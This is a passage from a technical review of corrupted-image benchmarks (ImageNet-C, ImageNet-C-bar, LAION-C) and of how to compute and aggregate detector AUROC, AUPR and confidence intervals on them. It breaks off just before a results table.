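Researchers who compare detectors on altered images of trained classes often take those images from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the dataset, described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, to measure how much accuracy classifiers lose on damaged photographs. They distinguished this problem from "unknown unknowns", for which they cite Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper on OOD detection. ImageNet-C therefore has no rule for which images a detector should flag, so anyone who uses it to test detectors has to add one.

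### How the corruptions work

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. A condition is one type at one severity. The 75 conditions contain 3.75 million images, but only 50,000 different photographs. Every copy keeps the label of its source image, even if that label is wrong, so the Denison barb labelled "electric ray" is mislabelled in all 75 conditions.

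The types fall into four families:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Gaussian noise, which can appear in photographs taken in low light, adds a separate random number to every colour value in the image:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

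A higher severity means a larger $\sigma$. Pixelation shrinks the photograph and enlarges it again, which leaves visible blocks of a single colour. For fog, the program generates a cloud-like pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, which fills a grid by repeatedly averaging neighbouring points and adding random offsets. It then lays the pattern over the photograph. Each image gets its own pattern because real fog varies even at the same density.

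ImageNet-C also has four extra corruption types, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant researchers to tune their methods on these instead of the 15 test types. Some later work uses all 19, so an average over "the ImageNet-C corruptions" can cover different types in different papers.

### The released files and the re-created versions

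Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, strongly recommends using these files instead of computing the corruptions in memory, so that everyone tests on the same images.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the released ImageNet-C files are significantly harder for classifiers than the same corruptions applied in memory. For this reason, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) treated the two versions as separate tests in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

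Other re-creations also differ. TensorFlow's version uses fixed random numbers and stores images at 224 by 224 pixels, and a later release corrected the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing. The YAMLE library replaced the motion-blur code. Researchers should therefore report which copy they used. When testing a detector, they should also crop and compress the clean images in the same way as the corrupted ones, because otherwise the detector's score may reflect the file processing.

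### The mean corruption error

The dataset's own measure starts from $E_{s,c}^f$, the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Suppose a classifier's errors on fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 65, 75, 80, 88 and 92%. The sums are 250 and 400, so the classifier's corruption error for fog is 250/400, or 62.5%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruption types, and lower is better.

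An mCE is easy to mistake for an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but that doesn't mean it gets 76.7% of the images wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich also list AlexNet's average errors, so multiplying the two columns recovers the approximate error rates of ResNet-50:

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 corruption error (%) | ResNet-50 error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 |
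| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 85 | 55 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 |
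| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 47 |

The last column averages about 61%. This agrees with *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020), which reports 39.2% accuracy, or 60.8% error, for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it gives the easy ones extra weight. Cutting a classifier's error by ten percentage points lowers the mCE by about 1.2 points if the corruption is brightness, but by only 0.7 if it is impulse noise.

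A classifier can also get a lower mCE by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. JPEG compression adds about 23 points to ResNet-50's clean error of 23.9% and about 17 points to AlexNet's 43.5%. ResNet-50's relative corruption error for JPEG is therefore 132%, although its ordinary corruption error is 77%. Averaged over all corruption types, the relative figure is 105%, so ResNet-50 loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does.

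Classifiers score better on both measures if their correct answers stay the same when an image is corrupted. A detector of altered images has to respond to the corruption, so a good mCE is no evidence that a network will make a good backbone for such a detector.

### What a severity level means

Severity levels can be compared only within one corruption type. Severity 3 brightness is stronger than severity 2 brightness, but severity 3 brightness and severity 3 noise may differ in strength. Averaged over the five levels, ResNet-50 correctly classifies 68% of brightness images and 23% of impulse noise images, compared with 76% of clean images.

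The difficulty of a corruption also depends on the network. AlexNet makes more errors on low contrast than on frosted-glass blur, while ResNet-50's error rate is about 13 points higher on the blur.

These differences change what a detection result means. A perfect shift detector would flag every corrupted image, but ResNet-50 still classifies about two-thirds of the brightness images correctly, compared with fewer than a quarter of the impulse noise images. Printing the backbone's accuracy for each condition next to the detection results helps readers tell harmless alterations from destructive ones.

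The mildest and most severe corruptions are the most awkward to test with. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". The mildest ones cause few additional errors for a failure detector to find.

At severity 5, the corruption may hide the object. Covariate shift assumes that the relation between image and label stays the same, but if noise has wiped out an ostrich, nothing in the picture supports the label "ostrich". Under the new-class rule, a detector should still accept the image, even though no person could classify it. Leaving out severity 5 avoids the worst of these cases but also removes the conditions in which a warning would be most useful. Reporting severity 5 separately is probably better for failure detection, where flagging such an image counts as correct if the classifier gets it wrong.

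The severity scale can be useful for pure shift detection even without accuracy figures. *On the Detection of Anomalous or Out-Of-Distribution Data in Vision Models* (2024) repurposed ImageNet-C for this. Its score breaks each image into frequency components, takes the first digit of every coefficient and compares the digits with Benford's law, under which about 30% of them should be 1. The paper tests whether stronger corruption produces larger deviations from the law. Because the score uses no classifier, a good result would show that it detects damage, but not whether the damage causes classification errors.

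Network features can also contain plenty of information about corruption. In *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark for editing the internal features of vision models, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on features from SigLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. The classifiers, trained on 500 pairs of clean and corrupted images, recognised shot noise and frosted-glass blur with a perfect F1 score. Unlike an ordinary detector, however, they were trained on examples of the exact corruption. The result suggests that a detector that misses these corruptions on SigLIP is not using information that the features contain.

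*A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) introduces a benchmark that is easy to confuse with ImageNet-C, because it also has "severity" levels and its task is called "C-OOD". The C stands for "class". The levels run from 0 to 10 and contain photographs of new classes, with no artificial corruption, ranked by how confident the tested classifier is about them.

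### Training that resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, but they allowed other distortions. This rule is incomplete because a permitted distortion can look very much like a forbidden one. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, using small photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained some networks on overlaid copies of images that had been shifted or otherwise moved, which look a lot like blur, and others on images with altered colours. Neither group was trained on motion blur, but the first did much better on it than a network trained on clean images, while the second did no better.

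To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues described each transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in a network's features:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$. They then drew many random transformations $a$ from a training scheme and took the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest one:

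$$d = \min_{a} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

The minimum is used because a few similar training examples are enough to keep the error on a corruption low. In one test, networks were trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur with less and less impulse noise. The error on impulse noise stayed low until its share was almost zero.

Across 512 training schemes on CIFAR-10, a smaller distance was associated with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but not for brightness and two others.

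Mintun and colleagues then built a second test, ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions that differ from the originals. They wrote 30 new ones, including warps, blurs and patterns that cover parts of the image, and kept the ten that lay furthest from ImageNet-C in feature space. They chose severities that gave an ordinarily trained network about the same average error as on ImageNet-C, and settled the selection procedure before looking at results for other training methods. With ResNet-50, they got these errors, in percent:

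| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds square patches of noise to the training images, while AugMix combines many simple transformations. The two methods tie on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its advantage and AugMix keeps more than half. Mintun and colleagues applied all corruptions in memory, so their error rates are not directly comparable with results from the released files.

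The ordinary network's error suggests that ImageNet-C-bar is not simply harder than ImageNet-C, and so do the results for five other networks that don't rely mainly on altered training images. Three of them did better on ImageNet-C-bar, one did about one point worse, and one hardly changed. Still, resemblance to the original corruptions may not explain every drop, because Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of artworks, looks nothing like them but also did worse. Results on ImageNet-C-bar also depend heavily on which corruptions it includes. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian barely beat ordinary training.

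Rusak and colleagues' results show the same effect without any new images. They trained a ResNet-50 on noise designed to fool it, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 51.1%, a gain of 11.9 points. With the three noise types left out of the test, the gain was 5.4 points, less than half as large.

Training on distortions similar to ImageNet-C's can reduce the number of errors left to detect. It can also make the features of corrupted images more like those of clean ones, which would help a new-class detector but could hurt a shift detector. The similarity between AugMix's distortions and ImageNet-C's may explain part of the AugMix-trained network's lead in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, where some of the images to accept come from ImageNet-C. Replacing those images with ones from ImageNet-C-bar would test this directly.

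Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. They consider the four extra types in ImageNet-C too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose.

### Models trained on web images, and LAION-C

The overlap is harder to avoid when a network learns from the open web. ImageNet's training photographs are fairly clean, but web collections contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures of all kinds of subjects. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images for all four families of corruption. A model trained on such data may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen these kinds of damage before, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a general ability to cope with unfamiliar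 images.

Their alternative, LAION-C, uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
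- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five levels, which Li, Klein and colleagues tuned so that accuracy falls from nearly perfect to chance, for either people or a mid-sized vision transformer. The levels are tied to performance more closely than those of ImageNet-C. They are still severe, with stickers covering about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest.

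The dataset starts from 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as "dog", "boat" and "tool". Applying six distortions at five levels each produces 131,040 images. Li, Klein and colleagues removed photographs that showed objects from more than one of the 16 classes. With only 16 classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%.

The LAION-C paper offers two further pieces of evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar to models. First, models do much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. But an image can be hard because most of the object is missing, so difficulty alone doesn't show that a distortion is new to the model. Second, the paper reports the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of features in two image collections. The distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between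 LAION and ImageNet-C. This is more direct evidence, though both distances depend on CLIP, the image-and-text model that supplied the features.

For the comparison with people, 19 students each classified 600 distorted images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose one of 16 icons. The accuracies are percentages averaged over the five levels. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the best overall score of any model in the main results.

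| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | Average human | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| All six | 19.9 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

EVA-G's lead comes from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. The best people scored higher on the other three. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images, about the same as the best human. The time limit may have lowered people's scores, and models may have recognised some objects from the background visible between the stickers.

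Most of the distorted images contain enough information to be classified. Li, Klein and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION and trained it further on images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. These gains also show how much accuracy on the same test can rise when the training data includes the test's distortions.

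LAION-C may also overlap with some models' training. EVA-G was trained partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that such training could explain why some models handle covered objects so well. If so, part of EVA-G's lead comes from practice on a similar task.

Models rank somewhat differently on ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means about 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both.

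These results are all about classifiers. Using LAION-C to compare detectors would require the same decisions as using ImageNet-C, and its mosaic tiles and stickers would add a complication because they are pieces of ImageNet validation photographs. If a detector relies mainly on small regions, every part of an image could resemble ImageNet content even though the image makes no sense as a whole.

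Web training also makes it less clear what "in-distribution" means. Many current backbones are trained on a large web collection and then on ImageNet-1k. A blurred ostrich is unusual in ImageNet-1k but may be ordinary in the full training data. If a detector on such a backbone accepts the image, that is a miss when "in-distribution" means ImageNet-1k alone, but not when it includes the web data. Reports of shift-detection results for web-trained backbones therefore need to state which training data the test treats as normal.

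## Computing a detector's AUC on corrupted images and combining the results

A comparison on ImageNet-C produces 75 AUROCs per detector, one for each condition, and many papers report little more than their mean. The mean depends on which images go into each AUROC and how much weight each condition gets, so two evaluators can rank detectors differently from the same detector scores.

### One AUROC for each condition

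The evaluator first runs the classifier and every detector on the clean images and all their corrupted versions. Saving the results in a table avoids having to run the network again for later calculations. The table has one row per image file, listing the source image, corruption type, severity, true class, predicted class and scores.

Each AUROC needs a group of images to flag and a group to accept. Their contents depend on the detection target:

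| Target | Images to flag | Images to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Corrupted images in the condition | Clean images |
| Classifier errors | Misclassified images in the condition | Correctly classified images in the condition |
| New classes | New-class images | Corrupted images in the condition |

Comparing 50,000 clean images with 50,000 corrupted ones pair by pair would take 2.5 billion comparisons, but sorting gives the same answer. Put all the scores in increasing order and number them from 1, giving tied scores their average position. If $R$ is the sum of the positions of the $n_1$ images to flag, and $n_0$ is the number of images to accept, then:

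$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R - n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1 n_0}$$

In the toy example from the first section, the clean images scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the images to flag, which are corrupted images here, scored 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the list of all eight scores from lowest to highest, the corrupted images are in positions 3, 5, 7 and 8. These positions add up to $R = 23$, so the AUROC is again (23 − 10)/16, or 0.81.

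The way code handles ties can decide the result. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, tested scores based on conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. One score, the number of labels in the set at an allowed error rate of 10%, had a mean AUROC of 50.00% over 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, with no variation between ten splits of the data, as would happen if every set had the same size and all scores were tied. Code that broke such ties by file order could have returned 0% or 100%.

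The AUROC also compares each corrupted image with every clean image, not only with its own clean version. Suppose three clean images score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and corruption adds 0.05 to each score. Although every score rises, the corrupted image scores higher in only six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. This is the right comparison for a deployed detector, which has no clean copy of the image to compare with.

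### Averaging over corruption types and severities

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) published the most detailed results of this kind in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* They trained generative models, which learn what ordinary images look like without class labels, on clean images only and tested them as detectors of altered images. They computed an AUROC for each of 95 test sets from CIFAR-10-C (19 corruption types at five severities) and 75 from ImageNet200-C, a 200-class version of ImageNet-C with images of 64 by 64 pixels.

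Several of the detectors use a normalizing flow, a network that calculates the probability density of an image. The log-likelihood score flags images with a low density. The typicality score flags images whose log-likelihood changes steeply when the pixels change slightly. A combined score adds up how far the log-likelihood and its steepness are from their usual values, in either direction. GLOW is an existing flow. CovariateFlow, the study's own model, predicts the fine detail in an image from its coarse structure. The diffusion model in the comparison reconstructs each image and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

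These are AUROCs on ImageNet200-C, in percent. The columns for single corruption types are averages over the five severities:

| Detector | All 75 conditions | Impulse noise | Contrast | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOW, log-likelihood | 36.2 | 92.7 | 2.0 | 10.1 | 44.4 |
| GLOW, typicality | 51.0 | 5.5 | 91.4 | 76.6 | 34.4 |
| GLOW, combined | 64.5 | 87.7 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 53.0 |
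| Diffusion model | 62.9 | 79.9 | 74.6 | 79.7 | 33.2 |
| CovariateFlow, log-likelihood | 25.5 | 82.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 38.7 |
| CovariateFlow, combined | 72.3 | 77.0 | 91.4 | 84.9 | 54.9 |

GLOW's typicality score has a mean AUROC of 51.0%, about the same as guessing, even though it separates low-contrast images well and ranks images with impulse noise almost perfectly backwards. GLOW's log-likelihood does the opposite, with an AUROC of 100% for impulse noise and 0.01% for contrast at severity 5. The contrast result is so low because GLOW gives nearly every low-contrast image a higher density than it gives clean images.

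Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of $a$ percent into one of $100-a$ percent. With its sign reversed, CovariateFlow's log-likelihood would therefore have a mean of 74.5%, which is higher than any figure in the first column. But its AUROC on impulse noise would be 18%, so it would be a poor choice for a camera with a failing sensor. Picking the sign after seeing the test results would be unfair, but a reader who saw only the means could not tell that the detector did so badly on impulse noise.

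Viviers and colleagues argue that only overall performance really matters, because nobody can usually predict which kind of damage will occur. This is a fair reason to test many types, but it doesn't make them equally likely. The weight each kind gets in the mean depends only on how many corruptions of that kind the dataset's makers included. Noise has one type fewer than each of the other three families, and giving all four families equal weight raises the mean AUC of GLOW's log-likelihood from 36.2% to 39.7%, while CovariateFlow's combined score stays at about 72%.

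The mix of corruption types doesn't always explain a difference between two means. GLOW's log-likelihood has a mean AUROC of 57.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 36.2% on ImageNet200-C. Viviers and colleagues attribute the fall to the smaller number of noise types in ImageNet200-C, but noise makes up almost the same share of both datasets, at four of 19 types in CIFAR-10-C and three of 15 in ImageNet200-C. Over the 15 types that the datasets have in common, the CIFAR-10-C mean is still 57.4%. Most of the fall comes from lower AUROCs on the same types. On frosted-glass blur, for example, the AUROC is 84.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 21.5% on ImageNet200-C.

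Averaging over corruption types can also make the effect of severity look smoother than it is. The mean AUROC of CovariateFlow's combined score rises at every step, from 64.2% at severity 1 to 80.0% at severity 5. On shot noise, however, the AUROCs at the five severities are 49.7, 37.7, 66.7, 87.4 and 96.1%. The dip at severity 2 probably occurs because that level of noise brings both components of the score close to their usual values. Used separately, the components have AUROCs of 52% and 46% at that severity, so the combined distance from normal is small.

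An appendix table with the AUROC for every corruption type and severity is enough for readers to find such cases. Reporting the lowest AUROC beside the mean in the main text would already show if a detector scores images with some corruption as more in-distribution than clean images.

### Why AUPR depends on the class ratio and AUROC does not

Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) instead. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, used it to measure how well scores separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10-C. They introduced DAPPr, a training method that makes a network express how plausible it finds different class probabilities. Their comparison includes an ordinary network scored with MSP and an earlier method, F-EDL. The AUPRs, in percent, are averages over 19 corruption types:

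| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| F-EDL | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| DAPPr | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 |

Recall is the share of positive images that a detector finds, and precision is the share of the images it calls positive that really are. Ni and colleagues treat in-distribution images as positive. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive images in the test, $t$ the recall at some threshold, and $f$ the share of negative images that the detector wrongly calls positive. Then:

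$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

$t$ and $f$ are each a share within one class, so adding more images of the same kind to either class doesn't change them. The AUROC depends only on $t$ and $f$. Precision also depends on $\pi$, so the AUPR changes with the class ratio even if the detector behaves as before.

In the sorting example, with corrupted images as the positive class, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6 as the threshold moves down the ranking and reaches each of the four corrupted images. Their mean, a common way to calculate AUPR, is 0.85. If the test contains three copies of every clean image, the precisions become 1, 1, 3/6 and 4/10, and the AUPR drops to 0.73, while the AUROC stays at 0.81.

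A random score has an AUPR of about $\pi$, the fraction of images that are positive. With 10,000 clean and 10,000 corrupted images per condition, $\pi$ is 50%, so an AUPR of 56.4% would be only slightly better than guessing. Pooling all 95 conditions of CIFAR-10-C against the same clean images would change the baseline to about 1% if clean images are positive, or 99% if corrupted images are. In the second case, a detector that hardly works could have an AUPR above 99%.

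The rise from 56.4% to 75.0% still shows better separation if the class ratio is the same at every severity. MSP measures the classifier's confidence, which falls as corruption gets stronger. Ni and colleagues took the figures for MSP and F-EDL from an earlier paper by Yoon and Kim, so comparing the rows also requires assuming that both papers used the same class ratio. Without that assumption, DAPPr's one-point lead over F-EDL at severity 5 means little. AUROCs would not require it, because they don't depend on the class ratio.

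### Confidence intervals and splits by source image

The 75 conditions of ImageNet-C share the same 50,000 source photographs. A cluttered photograph that gets a high anomaly score before corruption will probably get one in many of its corrupted versions too. A confidence interval that treats all the images as independent is therefore too narrow.

A simple formula gives a sense of how much too narrow. Suppose a test has $n$ photographs with $m$ versions each, every score has variance $\sigma^2$, and the scores of any two versions of a photograph have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean score is:

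$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For 75 versions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor in brackets is 23.2, so the true standard error is almost five times the one calculated as if the files were independent. AUROCs are more complicated than means, but the same dependence affects them.

Bootstrapping by source image accounts for this. Each round draws $n$ images at random with replacement from the $n$ source images. It includes the clean version and all corrupted versions of each image drawn, and includes them twice if the image is drawn twice. It then recomputes every AUROC and the final average for all detectors. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

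An evaluator comparing two detectors should record the difference between their AUROCs in each round. Both detectors score the same photographs, so a draw with many difficult images tends to lower both AUROCs, and the difference varies less than either figure alone. This matters when the gap is small, as in the study by Chau and colleagues, where MSP averaged 68.55% over 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C and the best conformal score averaged 68.93%, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.08. Those standard errors describe each method separately. To claim that one method beats the other, an evaluator needs the standard error of the 0.38-point gap.

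An interval of this kind covers the choice of photographs. It doesn't cover retraining the network or meeting a corruption outside the test.

Dependence also affects how the data should be split. If a method needs images for calibration, all versions of a photograph should go into the same part of the split. Chau and colleagues used 5,000 clean images to calibrate their conformal scores, and they disclose that corrupted versions of those images can appear in the evaluation. This overlap probably has a small effect, since calibration only determines how a class probability converts into a rank. MSP needs no calibration, so its result is unaffected.

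Other detectors could be affected more, and in either direction. A nearest-neighbour detector that stored the calibration images might wrongly accept a corrupted photograph because it is close to the stored clean version. A detector trained on examples of corruption might instead recognise the photograph and be credited with detecting the corruption.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) has a cleaner design. Each of its 200 trials uses 1,000 clean ImageNet images for calibration and only the corrupted versions of the other 49,000 for evaluation. The experiment measures how often prediction sets contain the true label, not AUROC, but the same split would work for measuring a detector's AUROC.

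### Pooled and macro-averaged AUROC

Instead of macro-averaging the separate AUROCs, an evaluator can put the images from all conditions into a single set and compute one pooled AUROC.

In shift detection the choice makes no difference, provided that every condition has the same number of images and uses the same clean set. A randomly chosen corrupted image comes from condition $c$ with probability $w_c$, the condition's share of the corrupted images. It then scores higher than a random clean image with probability $\text{AUROC}_c$, so:

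$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_c w_c\,\text{AUROC}_c$$

The same reasoning applies to new-class detection if all conditions use the same new-class images. In failure detection, however, pooling creates new kinds of pairs, such as a misclassified foggy image and a correctly classified noisy one.

Let $q_g$ be the share of images with corruption $g$, $\pi_g$ the classifier's error rate on them, and $p$ its overall error rate. A randomly chosen error comes from $g$ with probability $q_g\pi_g/p$, and a randomly chosen correct answer comes from $h$ with probability $q_h(1-\pi_h)/(1-p)$. Write $A_{gh}$ for the probability that an error from $g$ scores higher than a correct answer from $h$. The pooled AUROC then splits into two sums:

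$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_g w_{gg}A_{gg} + \sum_{g\neq h} w_{gh}A_{gh}, \qquad w_{gh} = \frac{q_g\pi_g\,q_h(1-\pi_h)}{p(1-p)}$$

The first sum covers pairs within a group, where $A_{gg}$ is that group's ordinary AUROC. The second covers pairs across groups, which the macro-average leaves out. For $K$ groups of equal size, pairs within a group make up at most $1/K$ of all pairs. This limit is 6.7% for the 15 corruption types and 1.3% for the 75 conditions, so the pooled AUROC depends almost entirely on comparisons across groups.

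*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example of how far the two measures can diverge. The example has three corruption types with equally many images, half of them misclassified. Detector A scores correct answers 4 and errors 5 under the first type, 8 and 9 under the second, and 12 and 13 under the third. It separates errors from correct answers perfectly within each type, so its macro-averaged AUROC is 1.00.

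In the pooled test, the error and the correct answer can come from nine equally likely combinations of types. A orders the three combinations within a type correctly. It also gets the three right in which the error comes from the higher-scoring type, but it gets the other three wrong. Its pooled AUROC is 6/9:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\times 3} = 0.67$$

Detector B gives every correct answer a score of 0. Whatever the corruption, it gives an error a score of 1 with probability 17/24 and −1 otherwise. Its AUROC is 0.71 both within each type and in the pooled test, so B wins the pooled test despite losing by a wide margin on every type.

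Testing the types two at a time would not show this. A's pooled AUROC is 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 for an equal mix of two types, and higher for any other mix of two. B scores higher than A only when all three types occur in similar proportions.

Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is. Movahhedrad and colleagues measured error rates for a ResNet-50 of 24.7% on mild brightness changes and 93.0% on severe impulse noise. If a detector recognises impulse noise, scores every noisy image above every bright one, and otherwise scores at random, its AUROC is 50% in each condition. AUROC is the share of pairs of an error and a correct answer in which the error gets the higher score. In an equal mix of the two conditions, 72% of these pairs consist of an error on a noisy image and a correct answer on a bright one, and the detector orders all of them correctly. It also gets half of the 26% of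 pairs within a condition right, and none of the remaining 2%, so its pooled AUROC is 85%.

The pooled AUROC is suitable when one threshold has to serve for all images. Recognizing that noisy images are riskier is then useful, and a detector that does so can get a higher pooled AUROC. The increase is only a fair measure of that benefit if the test has a realistic mix of corruptions. The macro-average is suitable when the condition is known and the system can set a separate threshold for each. Reporting both for failure detection takes little extra work, and a large gap between them is a sign that the detector's scores shift from one corruption to another.

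### The November 2026 audit of rankings under different mixes

A deployed camera won't encounter the 15 corruption types in equal numbers. In November 2026, Movahhedrad and colleagues tested whether rankings on ImageNet-C would survive any change in the proportions. For two detectors of the same classifier's errors, let $d_{gh}$ be the difference between their values of $A_{gh}$. Their gap in pooled AUROC under a mix $q$ is then:

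$$\Delta(q) = \frac{\sum_{g,h} q_g q_h\,\pi_g(1-\pi_h)\,d_{gh}}{p(1-p)}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines which detector wins. The audit searches for the numerator's lowest value over all possible mixes. If that value is not negative, the audit certifies the winner for every mix. If some mix gives a negative value, the audit reports that mix as a reversal.

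For four groups, an exact search is feasible. For 15, the audit checks a grid of mixes whose proportions are multiples of $1/m$, then corrects for what might lie between the grid points. If $\gamma_m$ is the lowest gap on the grid and $b$ the largest gap for any single type, the true minimum is at least:

$$\frac{m\gamma_m - b}{m-1}$$

With $m=4$, there are 3,060 mixes to check. Suppose the lowest gap among them is 0.01. If the largest single-type gap is 0.03, the bound is 0.003 and the audit certifies the winner. If the largest single-type gap is 0.05, the bound is slightly negative, so the case remains unresolved even though the winner was ahead in all 3,060 mixes.

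Movahhedrad and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 with fixed weights on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, applying each of the 15 corruption types at severities 1, 3 and 5. This gave 45,000 corrupted images, and the test included no clean images. They compared how well four scores detected the classifier's errors: MSP, the entropy of the class probabilities, the difference between the two largest logits, and energy. Four scores form six pairs, and comparing each pair at each severity gave 18 comparisons.

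They divided the source images into 342 for calibration, 316 for discovery and 342 for confirmation, keeping all versions of each image together. The discovery images determined which score was ahead in each comparison, and the audit then ran on the confirmation images. The results were:

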